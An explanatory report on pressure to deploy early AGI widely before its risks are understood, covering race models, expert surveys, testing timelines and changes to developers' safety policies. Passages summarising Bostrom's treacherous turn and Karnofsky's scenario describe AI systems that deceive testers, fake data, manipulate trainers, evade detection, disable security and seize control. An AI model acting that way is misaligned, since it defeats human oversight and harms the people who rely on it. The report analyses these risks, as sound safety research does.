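# Pressure to Deploy Early AGI Widely Before Its Risks Are Understood

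## What early AGI is and why its use could outrun knowledge of its risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do for pay. Early AGI means the first systems to reach that level, at a stage when people still know little about how they fail. Some AI researchers fear that companies, governments and armed forces will build these systems into their daily work during that stage and then find it hard to remove them.

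A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An adopter is a company, agency, armed force or other organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations. One firm can be both, since developers use their own models for programming and research. Wide deployment means use across many organisations, or throughout one, so that ordinary work depends on the system. For example, a hospital has deployed AI widely if it sends every referral through an AI system and has no other way of handling referrals. Occasional use, such as office workers asking a chatbot to polish an email, does not count.

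The strongest AI agents of late 2026 are forerunners of early AGI. An agent takes a goal, plans the steps, carries them out on a computer and checks the results, often with little supervision. These agents frequently complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their performance is still uneven, and their developers still find failures that earlier tests missed.

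### The argument in four links

The case for concern has four steps. Developers and adopters come under pressure to use AI soon, so they adopt it before they understand its risks. Their work then comes to depend on it. By the time the risks are clear, AI is so hard to remove that they keep using it despite its faults. The argument fails if any step doesn't happen, so the conditions for each step need to be specified separately.

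A useful product creates pressure to adopt it only if someone expects to lose more by waiting than they would gain from what a delay would teach them. They might expect a rival to win their customers, or an enemy to adopt the technology first. Researchers have built formal models of such races. A cautious organisation that expects to lose little by waiting will wait.

A buyer can refuse a product if a trial reveals its fault, so adoption can outrun knowledge of the risks only if testing misses the important failures or the people in charge see them and accept them.

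Adopters become dependent on AI when they give up the ability to work without it. An accounting firm that keeps its trained staff and old software can use AI for nearly everything and still switch it off. The firm starts to depend on AI when the staff leave or forget how to do the work, or when engineers build other systems that need the AI to run.

Finally, the difficulty of removing AI grows faster than the knowledge that would justify removing it. An adopter can replace one company's AI with another's, or it can stop using AI for the task, so that people or simpler software do it again. Switching products may be easy while giving up AI is nearly impossible. In that case, the adopter can escape a fault found in only one product, but not one that all the products share.

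### The Collingridge dilemma

Most of this chain is an older argument about technology in general, applied to AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology fairly easily but know too little about its harms to justify the effort, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

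Collingridge described how technologies become entrenched, and he called what it takes to correct a mistaken decision its "control cost". Genus and Stirling also recover parts of his argument that people who cite the dilemma tend to skip. In Collingridge's account, competition makes the problem worse because rivals perfect one version of a technology while nobody explores the alternatives. Experts with a stake in the technology also shield it from criticism. Scale matters because long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure save money when things go well but make corrections slow and expensive when things go badly. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. He advised keeping several options open, moving in small steps, and favouring low fixed costs where nobody knows how much a correction would cost.

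AI has a mixed profile by these measures. Data centres are about as capital-intensive as anything Collingridge studied, but an adopter can start with a subscription and cancel it. If adopters become entrenched, it will probably be less because of sunk capital than because of the changes they have made to their staff and procedures since signing up.

The main objection to the dilemma is historical. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, experience since the 1970s refutes the starkest version, in which adequate control is impossible. Industrial countries reduced pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. They could do so because the exhaust contained known substances with measurable effects, even when the engine was new. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse in advance, since rare accidents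 can arise in very complicated ways. But a limited number of competent organisations ran those systems, engineers built in several layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

It is unclear how far this comfort carries over to AI. The same article places AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, which tend to be difficult to control because one name covers many activities and the harm depends heavily on what people do with them. It also identifies new mechanisms of harm as a better predictor of trouble than new technology. It counts late control as a success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Like aviation, AI has few developers, but it has far more adopters.

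### Three kinds of risk

Whether AI follows the path of car exhaust therefore depends on the harm. An adopter can misjudge the risk of errors, misuse, or a system that pursues aims nobody intended.

Errors are plain mistakes, such as a customer-service system giving false information about a product. Ordinary use exposes common errors quickly because customers complain. Rare errors with large consequences take longer to appear, and by then an adopter may have retrained its whole staff.

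Misuse occurs when a person deliberately causes harm with a system that works as designed, for instance by writing malicious software with it. The scale of the harm depends on who gains access and what they think of doing, so a developer cannot determine this from laboratory tests alone.

Testing may not reveal whether a system has unintended aims, which researchers call misalignment. A capable system with such aims could behave well for as long as people are able to correct it. Adopters will usually learn more about a system's errors as they use it, but a long run of good behaviour could leave them more confident and no better informed about its aims.

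### How the idea entered writing on AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates that last possibility with a story in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), "Is the default outcome doom?" In the story, AI spreads through trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a drone firing on civilians. Engineers respond with smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A reviewer at the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) thought the chapter was the book's most important, but predicted that critics would attack its reasoning.

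In Bostrom's scenario, a research group then tests a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment, and it behaves well. Anyone who still objects to releasing it faces a history of false alarms and good safety statistics. They also face large industries with money at stake, governments that see the field as vital to the economy and to military security, and eminent scientists who have built careers on it. The researchers let the system out. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but it stops cooperating once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

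This story has no estimate of its likelihood attached. It shows how an accurate safety record could still mislead if the reasons for a system's good behaviour change as it becomes more capable. Unlike the system in the story, language models became fairly general while they were already on sale, so there is no single release from a sealed test, and adopters have had many more chances to notice faults.

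Bostrom's researchers think their system is safe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks why people would deploy a system that is in fact unsafe. He begins with the reasons to expect caution. If engineers could not stop cleaning robots from killing cats, we should expect few people to buy the robots, rather than many cats to die. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A sufficiently bad failure could also kill the people who chose to take the risk.

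Carlsmith also lists incentives to deploy: profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases or solving other social problems, the momentum of scientific work, the need to keep up with a competitor, and the wish to stop someone else deploying first. Several of these still apply even if the decision-makers know the system is flawed. It may earn money before it does harm, or they may expect the harm to be containable or rare. So Carlsmith worries most about systems that perform well enough in tests to be hard to resist deploying.

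Carlsmith adds that, as with carbon emissions, whoever deploys gets the benefit while society bears much of the risk, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Competition can then escalate, as each actor accepts more danger because the others have. But he notes that drug companies also gain from being first and have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market keep safety standards up. For his whole argument, of which deployment is one part, he estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

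In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this dilemma the AI deployment problem. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may allow someone less cautious to cause it instead. A few weeks later, he described one way things could go wrong in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), a post on his blog, Cold Takes.

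1. Companies use fairly limited AI for profitable jobs such as customer service.
2. The systems give false information, unsafe advice or offensive replies. Developers train them against this, the complaints fall, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety.
3. AI becomes about as helpful to research teams as a top human scientist, which speeds up AI development itself. Companies try open-ended instructions, such as "design a car that outsells the current ones", and reward whatever looks like success.
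4. More serious incidents follow. Systems fake data to make their algorithms look better, steal money through security holes and manipulate the people who train them. Developers again train against what they can see. The incidents become rarer, perhaps only because the systems have become better at avoiding detection.
5. Inside the companies, some staff ask for evidence that the risk is low before they license a larger model to military and financial customers. Their colleagues answer that a less careful company, or another country, would go ahead anyway.
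6. Mass deployment arrives. AI manages large companies' finances, helps politicians to draft laws and runs drone fleets.
7. Warning signs grow stronger. In one, AI systems at a bank disable its security so that another can rob it. Many people call for a halt, others object that their country would fall behind, and by the time investigators have diagnosed one incident, developers have already improved the system behind it and AI's share of the economy has grown.
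8. AI systems take control, and people can no longer take it back.

Karnofsky offered this story as a way to picture the danger. He thought its details were very unlikely to match the future, and he described his case for worrying about misalignment as far from watertight. The story supports the first two links better than the last two. It explains why people rush and why a falling count of incidents would reassure them. But removal fails mostly because everything moves so fast, and lost skills and switching costs hardly appear. Later work on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose influence as economies and states stop needing their labour, gives those factors more attention.

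### How experts rate the pressure

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 about 24 AI risks, including this competition. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For each risk in their field, experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They called the competition "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to build and deploy AI for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

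Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). Their estimate fell to about 7% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The experts seem to think people can relieve the pressure if they try, although Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure also has more room to fall.

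I would not lean on the exact percentages.

The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and in earlier research such specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters did. Many may also have joined because they were already worried. When the whole panel picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to dependence, ranked eighth on that list but 20th for severity. The panel's answers therefore support concern about hasty release more than concern about dependence, and the survey had no question about how hard it would be to remove a system.

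## Why rival developers deploy early even when they fear the result

Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait. Suppose a company can spend $10 million to launch a product that is equally likely to earn $100 million or lose $80 million. Launching today has an expected value of zero. If the company waits a year and learns which kind of product it has, it will launch only a good one, which gives it a 50% chance of netting $90 million. Leaving aside the cost of the delay, waiting is therefore worth $45 million. Greater uncertainty raises that value. If the product could earn $200 million or lose $180 million, launching today would still have an expected value of zero, but waiting would be worth $95 million. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account of this logic.

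A rival can reduce or eliminate the value of waiting. If there is a 50% chance that a competitor captures the whole market during the year, waiting is worth half as much, and if the competitor is certain to do so, waiting is worth nothing. Launching early for this reason alone is called preemption. But the economist Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that rival firms may all hold back when the outcome is uncertain enough.

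In these older models, if the first product fails, the company that launched it loses money, and the companies that waited learn from the failure without sharing the loss. An AI catastrophe, however, might also harm the developers that waited.

### A catastrophe that both developers share

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a model around that difference. Two developers can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

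- V, the value of AGI if it is safe
- π, the probability that it is safe
- D, the loss each developer suffers if it is not
- I, the leader's cost of deploying it
- S, the share of V that goes to the follower

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1−π)D

The term (1−π)D is the expected loss from a catastrophe, and it is the same for both. When a developer compares leading with following, it subtracts one payoff from the other and the term disappears. As long as the follower's share is below half, leading is better whenever:

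V > I / ((1−2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe, D, has dropped out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that I = 10, π = 0.5, S = 0, D = 200 and V = 100. The leader's expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the follower's is −100, so both developers would rather lead. The same is true for any V above 20, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above 220. Between 20 and 220, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", each developer rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 2,000, the top of the range moves to 2,020 and the bottom stays at 20.

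Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where fear restrains states because holding back offers some protection. A state that refrains from a first strike usually survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero rather than −100. With the same numbers, striking first would make sense only above 220, and that threshold rises as the war becomes more destructive.

A "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would therefore do little to slow the race. Both developers might conclude that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. They might also lower their estimate of π, the probability that AGI is safe. That would affect the choice, because an unsafe system earns nothing, but the effect is small. In the example, halving π to 0.25 raises the preemption threshold from 20 to 40, still far below AGI's value of 100.

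### How much liability would close the gap

Unlike D, which both developers bear, a cost that falls on the leader alone would not cancel. Suppose a regulator makes the leader pay an extra amount P if its system turns out to be unsafe. When the winner takes everything (S = 0), the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1−π)P)/π. If P = D, this equals the point at which deployment would be worthwhile without any liability, (I + (1−π)D)/π. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 20 to 220.

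The first draft of *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) gave the required liability as at least S(I + (1−π)D)/(1−S), which is zero when S = 0. Taken literally, this means a regulator would need no liability in a winner-takes-all race, where the pressure to deploy is greatest. That is an algebraic slip, since the draft's own equations give P = D. The current version drops the formula and sets the required liability at 2D. It has a stricter aim, which is to match the decision of a planner who counts both developers' losses and so would deploy only above V = 420. Even this planner ignores losses to everyone else. If the two players are companies, the calculation leaves out most of the people a catastrophe would harm.

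Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable accidents, and that a smaller sum would still help. The developer would deposit the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. This doesn't quite match the formula, in which the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of only (1−π)D, or 100 in the example, would give the same threshold of 220.

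Liability also does not remove the fear of coming second. With P = 200 and V = 220, the leader and the follower each have an expected payoff of −100. If V is higher, the leader would still deploy, even at a loss, because following would be worse.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither developer deploys. Both then get zero, which is better than −60 or −100. Tan can ignore this case only because he assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy.

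Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability p. Waiting is then worth −100p, so deploying at −60 is better only if p is above 60%. The size of the catastrophe also matters again, because it cancels out exactly only when the rival is certain to deploy. If D is 2,000, a developer should go first only if it is more than 96% sure that its rival would otherwise deploy. If a developer seriously doubts that its rival will deploy, fear of disaster gives it a reason to wait, and a warning shot could restrain it.

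In his defence, Tan argues that the race has already begun, so a rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before any race starts. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

Other models let developers keep adjusting to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm moves beyond what is safe, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which grows the further that firm goes. The result depends on how high that risk is, how quickly safety knowledge improves and how much the firms earn along the way. When all three are low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only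 outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both possible, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. At high levels, pacing is the only equilibrium.

This is close to the reverse of Tan's result, since here a large enough danger does slow the firms down. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up or slow down in response to each other. But they can respond only to what they see, so pacing becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide a new capability until it deploys it. Monitoring also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which describes firms that, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that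 the other will give up first.

Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, because he expects the first AGI to bring economic and military dominance. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 40. At a share of 40%, it would reach 100, and neither developer would gain by going first. The threshold would reach the planner's 420 only if the follower kept about 48%. Competition for ordinary customers is less extreme than this race, since adopters can buy from several developers.

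His comparison also treats AGI as equally likely to be safe whichever developer deploys it. In the model, safety improves with research time, but a developer that holds back gets no benefit from the extra time. If its restraint led the rival to deploy later, with a 70% chance of safety instead of 50%, following would also be worth −60, and the developer would no longer gain by rushing. On Tan's learning curve, getting from 50% to 70% would take about 74% more research time.

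The same reasoning can make the race worse. If a developer thinks its rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe, following is worth −120, and it should deploy first even if AGI has no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe, so it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The developers most afraid of disaster may therefore hurry the most, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as examples of this reasoning.

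### More rivals, and one that holds back

Two recent models address how the number of rivals changes the pressure when there are more than two developers, and whether one developer can slow the others by holding back. Both deal with how fast developers advance rather than when they release a system, but a faster race leaves less time to study each system before it goes into use.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts a larger share to speed and raises the chance of catastrophe. Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI, but above it they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that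 a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This is the same as Tan's cancellation, reached from a different starting point. The authors think it helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why some of them ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone would let a company slow down without falling behind.

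In the model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, more money can improve safety, because each firm can afford to spend on both speed and safety. The paper is also fairly optimistic about individual restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

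*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar contest, in which three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, they spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

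These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the developers would choose to race at that speed. The model calculates the 69 months from those inputs, and reaching that figure would require developers to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best result would be 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

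The calculation is more useful for showing why developers hurry. A racing developer will accept a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Part of the difference arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed adds for the group. Most of it comes from the contest for commercial leadership, even though that contest is far from winner-takes-all. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Developers can therefore face strong pressure to hurry without Tan's extreme assumption about the prize.

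This result requires a fairly high level of danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the gap is 21 percentage points rather than 69. Below about 12%, Gan can't reproduce the race, because no strength of competition would lead the developers to spend half their computing power on capability research. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are 5 to 10%. The researchers weren't estimating the risk in an all-out race, which should be higher, but their answers show how much the result depends on a probability nobody can measure.

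Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that the risk rises with the number of developers. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four. If each additional developer adds its own danger, each may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

They differ more on what one developer can achieve alone. When one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This fall is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller relative to what the developers would be worth without it, the rivals might even respond to modest restraint by speeding up. A pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, the White House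 Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments with no limit on speed, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people actually behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

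The researchers paired the participants and told each to act as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they tied.

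At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
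|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often those players chose Unsafe, but it did not. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but the researchers added that group only after seeing that the first players hadn't behaved as their model predicted.

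The players' similar behavior at 60% and 90% risk is surprising because the best strategy changes. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, starting with Unsafe worked better at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The players apparently knew that the risk was high but didn't adjust much to how high it was.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect was smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, when the analysis allowed for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others.

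The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the regressions, however, a lead made Unsafe significantly less likely only when both players had just chosen Safe, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left out a control for each player's first move (p = 0.113). In the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

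The incentives in this short online game were enough to make ordinary people take risks. The game can't show that competition was the cause, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. The unsafe choice also paid more in every round, so some players may simply have wanted the money. The game doesn't test Tan's model either, because a setback hit only the player who caused it, while his result depends on a disaster that hits everyone. Unlike developers, people playing for a few pounds have no board, regulator or reputation to consider.

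### Whether racing serves the racer

So far, this report has described racing as bad for everyone collectively but sensible for each developer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is also bad for the racer, including the likely winner. The paper is mainly about states, but its payoffs would fit any two rivals. The table shows what one side gets from each choice, first on the usual view and then after the paper's corrections.

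| One side's choice | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, on the usual view | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the corrections | 3 | 1 |

On the usual view, racing is better whatever the rival does. The first correction lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Proponents of racing often hope that technical research will make AGI safe in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that misaligned AI is only one of several dangers. Even if a developer built a system that does exactly what it is told, the world would still face the risk of deliberate misuse, a war to stop the leader, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Laws and institutions have to deal with much of this, and they can't adapt as fast as AI can improve. Racing also undermines the technical research, because much of it consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition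 keeps the developer from stopping when the result is bad.

The second correction lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring lasting control. A decisive advantage may require a long lead, which is hard to keep if rivals can copy or steal the leading system or sabotage its data centres. If AI does start to improve itself very quickly, the winner is also more likely to lose control of it.

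The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but in the paper's corrected table it is still never worse than refraining, and it is better if the rival races. The payoffs alone therefore don't justify restraint. They would if mutual racing were worse than losing, for instance because it risked human extinction, a possibility the paper mentions but leaves aside.

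Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore depends on each side influencing the other. Racing convinces a rival that it must race too, while holding back makes the rival less likely to start and leaves agreements and deterrence available. A critic could reply that a determined rival will race anyway, so holding back gives up the prize and avoids little of the danger. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. In July 2025 they didn't believe that a race was under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems, researchers who moved freely between countries and the many powerful models that anyone could download.

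Tan starts from the opposite premise, that the United States and China are already racing. Supporters of racing also doubt that the two countries could agree to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made an influential case for an American lead in 2024, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", according to the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

A developer can be fairly sure that its competitors will release another model soon, and that is enough to create commercial pressure. It has much less reason to be sure that a competitor would release a system that the competitor itself believed had an even chance of causing a catastrophe. Tan's result depends on this second kind of certainty.

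## What developers know about a system when they put it to use

Developers have to use tests to estimate the chance that a system is safe, and they have less time to run those tests when they are in a hurry. The race models assume that developers already know this chance.

### How long developers test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its testers only days to assess new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the new schedule "reckless". The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025). OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

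All these accounts come from one newspaper's anonymous sources. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything on sale at the time, while many later models are updates to systems that millions of people already use. Automation helps only with questions that a computer can score.

Anthropic's safety policy once called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

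Some studies of a model's risks take longer than building the next model. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk of helping someone make a weapon. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, either. To learn more, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

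Outside testers can help only if the developer gives them the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

### Promises that depend on rivals

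The leading developers publish safety frameworks describing what they will test for and which safeguards they will add if a model proves dangerous. Some of these promises depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI revised its framework less than a week after the Financial Times report. Press coverage such as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) focused on the company's decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But the revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework from the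 same year has a looser provision, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The reasoning behind both clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is plausible for misuse but much weaker for a system with unintended aims, because a second such system adds a second danger.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in the first version of its policy. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it didn't make sense to make "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead",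 PC Gamer reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made similar remarks, according to Semafor, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly and were paying more attention to competitiveness than to safety. And one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Researchers at RAND had described the highest level of security against theft, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

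The company now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
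| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the situation that creates the most pressure, a close rival with weak safeguards. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, it must publicly explain the comparison, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

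Anthropic's argument about feasibility is strong, since a company can't keep a promise to do the impossible. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason for changing the policy. Under the old policy, the company handled doubtful cases by adding the stricter safeguards, and it found the burden reasonable. So the old rule worked while it was easy to follow, and Anthropic replaced it before reaching a level at which following it might have been hard. The argument about competitors depends on how they would respond to a pause, and the race models differ on that.

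### The developer is the first adopter

Most public debate about testing concerns release, but a developer's own staff can use a model long before customers see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only the organisation that built the system can use it.

Stix and colleagues describe an incentive that ordinary products don't create, which is for a developer to use its best system internally and not sell it. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that can do part of their job helps to build a better model, which can do more of it, so the leading company pulls further ahead. That company may then prefer to keep its best system to itself, because rivals could learn from anything it sells. The internal system may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version.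 When Stix and colleagues wrote, there was no public evidence about how carefully companies checked models before using them internally.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. For every day of human work in the research organisation, AI agents did the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October median at $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

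The agents were far from reliable enough to work alone. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In the six months to August, more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI adopted these agents on a large scale while they still failed often. That can be sensible if researchers catch the failures, but they can't examine everything closely when there are three days of machine work for each day of human work.

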